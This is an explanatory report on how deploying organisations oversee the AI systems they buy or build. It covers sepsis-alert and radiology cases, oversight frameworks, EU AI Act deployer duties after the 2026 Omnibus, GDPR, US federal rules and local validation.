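# Assessing whether an organisation can oversee the AI it deploys

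## What it means for an organisation to oversee an AI system

Hospitals, banks and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, score loan applicants and sort benefit claims. Much of this software comes from outside companies, which test how often it is right on a chosen set of cases before they sell it. These tests do not show whether staff at the organisation using the software can tell that an output is wrong, whether they may reject it, or whether anyone can switch the system off. To find that out, an assessor has to examine the organisation itself.

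The Epic Sepsis Model, a program widely used in US hospitals, scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and alerts staff when a score reaches a set threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts in the weeks around the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Total daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose 43%, from 953 three weeks before the first case to 1,363 three weeks after it, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported the excess, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020.

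Imagine that a second hospital had the same model, threshold and surge in alerts, but its nurses had nobody to report to and no one on site had permission to turn the alerts off. An accuracy test would give the same result for both hospitals. The second hospital is invented because Wong and colleagues did not report how the other hospitals in their sample reacted. They also did not check whether the alerts were correct, and some of the rise may have been justified because the patients who remained in hospital that spring were sicker than usual. The Michigan pause is therefore evidence that the hospital's staff noticed a change and had a way to act on it, not that the model was wrong.

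Accuracy can also change when a system is used in a new place. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites an algorithm for diabetic eye disease that found 87% of cases in validation but only 60–80% in public-health settings in northern India, partly because the cameras there took poorer images. Someone on site has to notice such a drop, and the validation figure doesn't measure whether anyone would.

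Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) write in *Beyond Model Readiness* that existing guidance recommends human review but offers no way to confirm that qualified reviewers, the authority to override and routes for referral exist. They work at an AI research centre in the Philippine Department of Education and draw on two anonymised projects in a large public school system. One tool estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs. Its developers had an early model within two months, but the tool has reached only about a dozen schools, in part because qualified staff must be available to see the children it flags. The other tool looks for signs of learning difficulty in recordings of children reading aloud. Before wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see the risk scores, formal referral routes and safeguards against stigmatising labels. Two cases cannot establish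 how common the problem is, and some of the delay had other causes, such as training images from too few schools. The cases do show officials holding back a promising model for reasons that testing the model would not have revealed.

### The basic terms

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *provider* as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. Under these definitions, Epic is the provider of the sepsis model and the University of Michigan is a deployer. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards and runs it under its own name is both.

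*Human oversight* is deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who intervene when its use creates a risk. An *overseer* is a person whose assigned work includes both. An *override* is a human decision to reject or change one of the system's outputs, as when a caseworker approves a claim that the software scored as suspicious. Overseers can also intervene in other ways, such as pausing the alerts for a whole hospital.

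*Oversight capacity* is the information, skill, time, authority and procedures that let a deployer notice and correct an AI system's failures. This capacity is specific to each system. Legara and colleagues point out that a hospital or ministry can be "AI ready" in a broad sense and still lack the trained operators or referral routes that a particular model requires.

### Capacity, demand and what people actually do

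An organisation can have the capacity to oversee a system and leave it unused. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, draw the distinction in a paper about AI companies that hand parts of their own research to AI systems. Alongside capacity they place *oversight achieved*, meaning the understanding and control that people really exercise, and *oversight demand*, meaning the amount that the activity requires. They then define an *oversight gap*:

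oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

An organisation may forgo oversight that it could carry out, because of cost or negligence. The subtraction therefore does not include capacity, even though capacity limits what people can achieve.

The distinction between lacking capacity and not using it also applies to deployers. Suppose an AI system at a benefits office scores 1,000 claims a day, and 500 of them need a human check. The staff could check 200 properly but check only 120 because their managers reward speed. That leaves 380 claims without a proper check. The office lacks the capacity to check 300 of these, and can deal with them only by hiring people or using the system on fewer claims. It already has the capacity to check the other 80, so hiring would be the wrong remedy for those.

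Real cases are more complicated. A count of checks gives a careful review and a glance the same weight, and the figure of 500 is a judgement. People disagree about how much cost and delay oversight is worth, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand rather than set an absolute level.

Such changes can come quickly. The sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% in six weeks, though no hospital had decided to rely on it more. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. Demand for oversight also grows when a system makes more errors or when each decision matters more. Capacity may shrink at the same time if the organisation uses the system to replace the staff who would have checked it.

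### Monitor, assess, decide, intervene

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for what overseers do. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and combines computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight must be deliberate, catching a problem by luck does not count, and the organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Several people or organisations often share the work. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

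That criterion is hard to apply directly. A hospital cannot count the injuries that would have occurred without its overseers, and its incident log may be short because the model is good, because the overseers are good, or because staff do not file reports. An assessor therefore has to examine the oversight process and the conditions that make it possible.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate the process with a tool for detecting bleeding in CT scans of the head. The *task layer* consists of the tool, the radiologists who use it to make diagnoses, and the protocols and computer systems around them. The *oversight layer* around it has its own people, software and rules for monitoring the diagnostic work and intervening. One person can have a role in both layers. A radiologist who uses the tool to reach a diagnosis is also overseeing it when they notice that an output is wrong.

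Suppose the tool marks a harmless calcium deposit as a haemorrhage. The radiologist *monitors* the output by comparing it with the image, earlier scans and the patient's history, and finds that it does not fit them. The radiologist then *assesses the risk* by considering how likely an error is and what would happen to the patient if the clinical team acted on the output. The radiologist *decides* to override the tool and *intervenes* by correcting the report. The intervention changes the situation, so monitoring starts again.

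The four steps are worth separating because oversight can fail at any of them. A radiologist may never see the discrepancy, or may see it and think it trivial. Another may decide to suspend the tool and then find that only the IT department can do so.

The standard of success varies as well. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. In *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Error detection* is harder, because people must find wrong outputs while the system seems to be working normally. A hospital that copes well with a server outage may still miss a plausible false finding. *Synergy* is the hardest, because people must correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that people and system together do better than either would alone.

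### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Some failures of an AI system are invisible to the clinicians who use it. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the sepsis model before anyone evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who worked with it daily had not recognised this, because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from individual cases how a model performs across a population.

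Gaube and colleagues therefore divide the oversight layer into at least three. For the head-scan tool, they work as follows.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Radiologists reporting the scans | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they monitor | Single outputs, against the image and the clinical context | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Audit findings, adverse event reports, signs of use outside the approved purpose |
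| When | Continuously | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or software updates | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents |
| Risk they assess | Harm to this patient | Repeated or widespread harm | Breach of rules, or unacceptable risk at scale |
| How they intervene | Override the output, seek a second opinion, escalate | Recalibrate, restrict or suspend the tool; change protocols and training | Require retraining of the model, restrict or withdraw approval |

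The layers of oversight depend on each other for information. A radiologist who overrides the AI tool protects one patient. If the radiologist also reports the discrepancy, a safety officer can see that similar reports have accumulated since the last software update. A clinical lead can then suspend the tool for the affected conditions and notify the vendor, and a governance committee can limit its use to certain groups of patients.

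Oversight tends to weaken when it relies on people to report errors. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes interviews with radiologists who monitor AI tools. Several said that colleagues do not record AI errors consistently, because it means extra work with little incentive. One did not consider an on-screen agree-or-disagree button to be monitoring, because it depends on users choosing to click it. Reports also need to lead to action. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of how hospitals look after AI systems in use, found that monitoring led to action more readily when it was linked to a process for correcting problems and to local staff who could interpret the signals.

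The framework covers everyone who oversees the tool, including people outside the organisation that deploys it. Regulators in the compliance layer do not add to a hospital's own capacity for oversight. In the systemic layer, a hospital that bought its model can suspend it or narrow its use, but usually needs the provider to retrain it. An assessment of one organisation has to identify which of these interventions that organisation can make alone.

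### Five preconditions, and the facts that bear on them

Gaube and colleagues argue that the loop can work only if monitoring meets three preconditions and intervention meets two. They based these on theories of perception and earlier work on oversight. They also used a documentation template to apply the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology, which shows that specialists can describe real work in these terms. They did not measure whether organisations that meet the preconditions prevent more harm.

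*Information availability* means that the relevant cues reach the overseers in time. The facts to look for are whether the organisation logs outputs, receives estimates of the system's uncertainty, and checks the system on its own cases. Many organisations do not check. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that among 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% looked for bias.

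*Information detection* is a separate condition because overseers can miss cues that are available to them. It depends on screen design, training and, above all, how much else competes for the overseer's attention, so the number of alerts per shift and the minutes available for each case are both relevant. Mirugwe notes that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and the burden on workflow as much as to the model's failings.

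*Information interpretation* is the step from noticing a cue to judging how likely and how serious a problem is. Experience and prior beliefs shape that judgement. The organisation can support it with a written standard for what counts as a faulty output. It can also tell overseers what later happened in the cases they judged, because a radiologist, for example, can learn little from reading a scan without finding out whether the patient had a bleed.

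*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, can undermine both detection and interpretation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies, distinguishes errors of commission, where people act on a wrong recommendation without verifying it, from errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who know of it and follow the system anyway. Better information might help the first group but would do little for the second.

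On the intervention side, *oversight capability* covers whether overseers are able to act. It includes authority, expertise, willingness, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with others who share the responsibility. Gaube and colleagues build on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who require four things of an effective overseer: power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge, intentions that fit the role, and self-control. They define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. A job so dull that attention inevitably drifts can make this impossible.

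Job plans, software permissions, shift patterns and performance targets are evidence of whether an overseer has the time and authority to do the job. In the interview study, some radiologists had dedicated time for AI work, while one had done it unpaid and without recognition of the hours. Two hospitals could name an overseer in identical policy documents but differ in whether that person gets paid time for the work.

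Finally, *intervention feasibility* requires a suitable action that is practicable in the circumstances. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. An assessor can test the button and trace a sample of overrides to see whether the final decisions changed. Feasibility also depends on cost, effort and the *fallback*, the way the work gets done when the system is off. Gaube and colleagues note that many air traffic organisations keep basic backup systems with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. A hospital that has cut its night staff because an AI tool sorts the scans may have too few people to read them when the tool is off, even if the off switch works.

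## What the law asks of deployers

In the European Union, several of these preconditions will soon be legal duties. The AI Act's strictest rules for permitted uses apply to *high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates the credit of loan applicants. Article 26 sets out what deployers of these systems must do about staff, data, monitoring and records. It does not require them to measure whether overseers catch errors, so a complete compliance file is weaker evidence of oversight capacity than it looks.

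### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk under Annex III or Annex I of the Act. Annex III lists uses, including recruitment, access to public benefits and credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws. A system falls under Annex I if it is a product regulated by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A tool that finds bleeding in head scans is normally an Annex I system because it is a medical device.

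The deployer duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act. Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management at providers.

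These dates will not matter for many deployers, because a system already on the market before the rules start to apply stays outside them until its design changes significantly. The recitals of the Omnibus extend this to later units of the same type and model. A lender that buys an unchanged credit model in 2029 may therefore have no Article 26 duties for it if the provider first sold that model in 2026. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. To determine whether Article 26 binds an organisation, an assessor has to ask when the model first went on sale and what the provider has changed since.

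The duties also differ by use, as four typical deployers show.

| Deployer and use | Listed in | Duties for new systems start | Impact assessment under Article 27 | Notice to the person affected under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency scoring claims | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Private manufacturer sorting CVs | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No | Yes |
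| Hospital using a medical device to find bleeds | Annex I | 2 August 2028 | No | No |

The result in the hospital row may surprise patients. It arises because the impact assessment and the notice are both required only for systems listed in Annex III. Other laws may still require the hospital to notify patients.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Together, these measures must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

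Article 26 then requires the deployer to supply the people for human oversight. The instructions for use link the two articles, because the provider uses them to specify which measures the deployer must put in place. The deployer can decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out those measures.

The split of duties between provider and deployer helps an assessor work out who is at fault. Suppose the provider of the head-scan tool has built in a working stop function, but the hospital lets only its IT department use it. The provider has done its part, and the hospital has left its overseer without the authority to stop the tool. If the product offers no way to reject a finding, the failure is the provider's, and the hospital cannot fix it by adding staff. The split works less well when the provider's instructions say only that a qualified person should review the outputs.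 The deployer's duty to follow the instructions then adds almost nothing, because they contain no further detail to follow.

The provider's share of these duties may shrink for Annex I systems. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Those ranges include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital could keep its full staffing duty while medical device law replaces the matching duty on the company that sold it the tool.

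The Act sets a minimum number of people to check an output in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Although Article 14 covers providers' obligations, the deployer has to find the second person for every shift. Evidence of these checks should be easy to get, because Article 12 requires the systems' logs to record who verified each result.

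The law requires two people to verify a match separately, but it does not settle whether the second may know what the first concluded. Both may also be looking at the same persuasive match score, so adding a second checker does not necessarily make the process twice as safe. There is also a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the fields in which a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

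### Article 26, duty by duty

The last of the twelve paragraphs reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26* obliges deployers to cooperate with the authorities, but it does not list the documents they must produce. Readers have to infer from the wording of each duty what a regulator could reasonably request.

Deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system according to its instructions. A regulator could compare the instructions with the deployer's own procedures, its software settings and a sample of cases. If the instructions limit a tool to new benefit claims and the logs record staff using it on renewals, the deployer is clearly in breach. However, "appropriate" is undefined, and the article contains no guidance for deployers whose instructions are vague.

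The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that deployers may take on a provider's obligations if they put their own name on a high-risk system, modify it substantially, or repurpose an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a benefits office that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank claimants could take on the Article 14 duties as well.

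The staffing duty matters most for oversight capacity. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Relevant evidence includes the overseers' names, job descriptions, training records, software permissions and rotas. The law does not define any of the four qualities. It sets no minimum training, required qualification or limit on how many cases one person may oversee, and the duty does not mention time. The natural reading is that an overseer with twenty seconds per case lacks "support", but a deployer could argue otherwise until a court or the Commission settles the question. Deployers cannot hand the whole job to a second AI system, because the overseers must be natural persons.

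Deployers must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only to the extent that they control the data. An EU clinic that chose its own cameras, for example, would be responsible for poor images like those that hampered the eye-disease algorithm in India. A regulator could ask it for image-quality checks, or for a comparison between its patients and the population described in the system's instructions. It remains open how representative the data must be and what counts as control, for instance when a benefits office receives its data from another ministry.

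This duty does not require deployers to carry out *local validation*, which means testing the system on their own cases and population, or to check for bias. The Omnibus added an Article 4a that lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously the Act gave only providers that legal basis. Deployers can no longer cite the AI Act's limits on this data as a reason for not looking for bias, but the new article states that it "does not create any obligation" to do so.

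Deployers must monitor the system according to the instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider. The same paragraph requires them to suspend a system that presents a risk and to report serious incidents. For ordinary monitoring, a regulator could request the monitoring plan, the figures the deployer tracked, minutes of meetings where someone discussed them, and messages to the provider. The instructions determine which figures to track, how often, and what change should prompt action. If they mention no error rate, a deployer could monitor little more than whether the software is running, which would not have exposed the cases that the sepsis model missed. The Act treats banks and other financial institutions as fulfilling their monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law, so the evidence will be in their internal governance records.

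Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. Evidence of compliance includes the logs, the retention settings and the contract clause that gives access to them. That clause matters because the article does not specify who controls logs on a vendor's servers. A bigger limitation is that, outside remote biometric identification, the Act does not expressly require a log to show who reviewed an output or whether that person rejected it. An organisation can therefore hold every required log and still be unable to calculate its *override rate*, the share of all outputs that people reject or change. Six months is also short for some decisions, because a claimant who learns of an error after eight months may find that the logs have been deleted.

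Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A dated notice would prove that they did. The article does not specify what the notice must explain, and it gives workers no veto. Deployers must also inform people outside the organisation when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The letters, forms or web pages that carry this information would be the evidence. The article does not specify when this notice is due or how detailed it must be, and it does not require the deployer to name an overseer or explain how to reach one. This misses an opportunity for oversight, because a claimant who knows that software scored the claim, and whom to call about it, is one of the better sources of error reports an agency can have.

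The most precise duties in Article 26 apply to public bodies. A public authority must check that the system is in the EU's database and may not use it if it is not listed. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except for some initial identifications. They must document each use, report annually, and not take any decision with adverse legal effects based only on a match. An inspector can check most of these duties with yes-or-no questions, but can't check "competence" or "support" that way.

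Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure is the maximum for small and medium-sized companies and, since the Omnibus, for somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Enforcement depends on national authorities, which many member states were slow to set up. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* counted five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) that had notified their contact points by summer 2026, with three more awaiting final national decisions. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain a deployer's documents by asking the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the deployer where necessary.

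### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to write down, before first use, how a system could harm people's rights. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as schools or social housing, when they use an Annex III system. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A private manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do this, although a biased screening tool can shut people out of work.

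The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, the length and frequency of use, the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also describes how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance and complaints procedure. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and must update the assessment when any part goes out of date.

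For an assessor of oversight capacity, the section on human oversight is the useful part of an Article 27 assessment, because it commits the organisation to a written plan that others can later compare with rotas and permissions. However, the organisation writes this plan before anyone has overseen a live case. Article 27 also lets a deployer in a similar case rely on an earlier assessment, or on one that the provider carried out. Although a provider can describe the risks of its product well enough, it cannot know whether a particular benefits office has anyone free to check the outputs at a given time.

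The Omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. Many deployers already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law, and they may now refer to its relevant sections or copy them into the new assessment. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act, must supply a template questionnaire. By November 2026, the European Commission had opened a draft of the template for comment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

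### AI literacy, the duty that already applies

Article 4 covers every deployer, whatever the risk class of its system, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The original version required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Under the amended version, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". They must do the same for others who operate AI on their behalf, and take into account people's existing knowledge, the context of use and the people on whom the system is used. A new sentence adds that nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

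The Future of Privacy Forum reads this change as a move away from requiring a sufficient, measurable level of staff knowledge. Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether staff knew enough, whereas now a course catalogue and an attendance list are substantial evidence of compliance, even if half the participants learned nothing.

However, the Omnibus did not change the Article 26 competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems. From December 2027, a benefits agency will not have to guarantee any level of AI literacy among its caseworkers in general, but the people it assigns to oversee a new claims-scoring system must have the necessary competence. An Article 4 training certificate is not enough to show that they do.

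### Guidance that deployers are waiting for

The Commission could fill many of these gaps with guidelines. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's programme for 2026, which included guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 but sets no deadline for them. In May 2026 the Commission still described guidelines on deployers' obligations as future work, and the Future of Privacy Forum's list of documents published by that summer does not include them. Deployers therefore have a draft questionnaire for Article 27 but no official explanation of what "necessary competence" means.

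On 19 May 2026, the Commission published its draft on how to classify systems. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a consultancy's summary, lists human involvement among the criteria that the draft clarifies. Under the draft, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Classification depends largely on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and a CV-ranking tool serves recruitment whether or not a recruiter makes the final choice. The Act does exempt some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption depends on what the system contributes to the decision, which a person's approval at the end does not change.

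If the final guidelines keep this position, companies will have one less reason to appoint token reviewers, because placing a person between the software and the decision would not exempt them from Article 26. Article 26 already requires such a person once the system is high-risk. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

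### Two complaints about the Act

Businesses and lawmakers have complained that the Act burdens organisations that use AI. The recitals of the Omnibus state that the original literacy duty created "an additional compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises", but give no figures. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups think the classification draft leaves legal uncertainty and could cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. Their concern about reach is reasonable, because the draft counts a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An office that bought an assistant for drafting letters might then have to work out whether its own use creates any duties.

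The opposite complaint is that the Act does not require anyone to test whether oversight works. Article 26 goes further than the guidance that Legara and colleagues criticised, because a regulator can at least demand names and training records. But it does not require deployers to measure how well their overseers catch errors. Two benefits offices could have identical records, with named overseers, training certificates and six months of logs. If an assessor slipped ten *planted test cases*, each with a known AI error, into each office's workflow, staff in one office might catch nine and staff in the other only two.

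Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but this requirement applies to the product. A provider can try to show before sale that the product meets it, using test users of its own choosing who are unlikely to have a backlog of work.

There are reasons for the law's restraint. A small deployer's test would be small and its results noisy. With ten planted cases, an office that catches seven may be no better than one that catches five. A fixed pass mark in legislation would also tempt deployers to train staff for the test. These are stronger arguments against writing a number into the Act than against requiring deployers to test at all.

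Both complaints can be true, because paperwork can be expensive and still reveal little. The Omnibus responded to the complaint about cost by delaying the duties, softening Article 4 and letting deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments. None of these changes gives a regulator better evidence that an overseer would notice a wrong output. The guidelines on Article 26 are the obvious place to address that, for instance by treating the results of planted cases as good evidence of competence.

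### Data protection law and the US federal rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

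Under the AI Act, a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a human is involved, but human involvement can take a decision out of Article 22 altogether. This gives organisations a motive to exaggerate the role of their reviewers, so data protection authorities have developed tests of whether an intervention is meaningful. The Court of Justice limited this way of avoiding Article 22 in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

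The United Kingdom has replaced the general restriction on significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement with safeguards, set out in Article 22C of the UK GDPR and applicable since 5 February 2026. Organisations may take such decisions more freely than in the EU, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An assessor in the UK would therefore look for a working route to a human reviewer after the decision, whereas Article 26 of the EU AI Act concerns people who watch the system while it runs. An organisation could be good at reviewing decisions afterwards but poor at monitoring the system, or the reverse.

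In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises US federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-25-21. It covers agencies' use of *high-impact AI*, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they deploy it, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They must also train and assess the people who operate it. These requirements come closer to measuring oversight capacity than Article 26 does, because the agency must do the testing itself and must assess its operators as well as instruct them. The memorandum sets no detection rate that operators must reach, and it binds only the federal government.

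Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. Evidence of compliance comes largely from the agencies, which publish yearly inventories of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers. An inventory can show that an agency considers its operators trained, but someone has to watch those operators work to learn whether they would reject a wrong output.

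## What a deployer can know about a system it bought

A trained operator can reject a wrong output only if some evidence shows that it is wrong. Part of that evidence comes from the case itself, such as the scan or the claimant's file. The rest is about the system: what it is for, where it tends to fail, how often it errs on local cases, what it has done so far and whether it has changed. A deployer that built its own model can look most of this up, but one that bought the model has to get some of it from the provider.

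| Information | What the deployer can produce | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A list of what staff really use the system for | The purpose, users and conditions the provider designed it for |
| Known failure modes | Errors it finds on its own cases | Errors that other customers report or that developers found |
| Performance on local cases | Test results on its own cases and population | A way to run the system on past cases or in the background |
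| Logs | Records of what staff did with each output | Records of inputs, scores and model versions, if the system runs on the provider's servers |
| Notice of updates | Signs of a change, from re-running a fixed set of cases | Advance warning and a description of the change |

The provider and the deployer often each hold only part of the information needed to assess a system. A provider with 200 hospital customers may hear within days of a fault that any one hospital would take years to notice, but it will not hear of a fault with a local cause, such as a clinic's poor cameras, unless the clinic reports it. Checking whether overseers reject the right outputs requires matching the provider's record of each output with the deployer's record of what a person then did. A deployer cannot do this if it receives its logs as monthly totals.

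Deployers depend on providers most for news of updates. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members, who advise on AI in finance, discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. An unannounced update can make an overseer's experience misleading. For example, a radiologist who has learned that a tool mistakes calcium deposits for bleeds will keep discounting such findings after the provider fixes the fault.

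In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to cover much of the right-hand column in the instructions for use, including the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it creates risks and how to collect its logs. The article starts to apply on the same delayed dates as the deployer duties and sets no notice period for later updates.

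### What UK financial firms know about the AI they buy

Banks and insurers have more money and more experience of checking models than most deployers, so their answers are a fair guide to what a well-equipped buyer can find out. The figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets. The two regulators published it on 26 October. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire.

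Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated as high-materiality, meaning most important to the business, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Across all the AI systems that firms reported, the share was 39%.

Only 24% of responding firms reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for AI they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. At least a few firms must have reported both deep knowledge and this reliance, since 24% and 81% add up to more than 100%.

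Firms rated their own knowledge, and they may have meant different things by "deep" and "adequate". The respondents also differed between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, and the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so the third-party shares describe heavy users better than typical ones. High-materiality systems fell from 16% to 7% of all systems over the same period, although their number rose. Some of the rise from 35% to 53% may therefore reflect changes in who answered and in what they counted. The gap between 24% and 77% is harder to attribute to such changes because both figures come from a single survey.

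It is less clear how much deep knowledge an overseer needs. Participants at Bank of England roundtables with firms said that the traditional compliance emphasis on a model's inner workings is untenable for complex AI (Financial Institutions News, *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). They have a point, since doctors learn when to distrust an MRI image even though few could explain how the scanner reconstructs it. But a firm that gives up on understanding a model has to monitor the model's behaviour instead, and many firms don't. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

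### Local validation, step by step

Local validation lets a deployer learn how a system behaves without seeing inside it. An assessor who asks for evidence of this validation should be able to follow it through five stages.

A deployer should test the system on a sample of its own recent cases, including cases the system did not flag. A benefits office that investigates only flagged claims will learn how many alarms were false, but not how many wrongful claims the software missed. The best approach is to run the system in the background before launch and hide its outputs from staff, because people who act on the outputs change the results. For example, if a nurse treats a flagged patient early and prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm.

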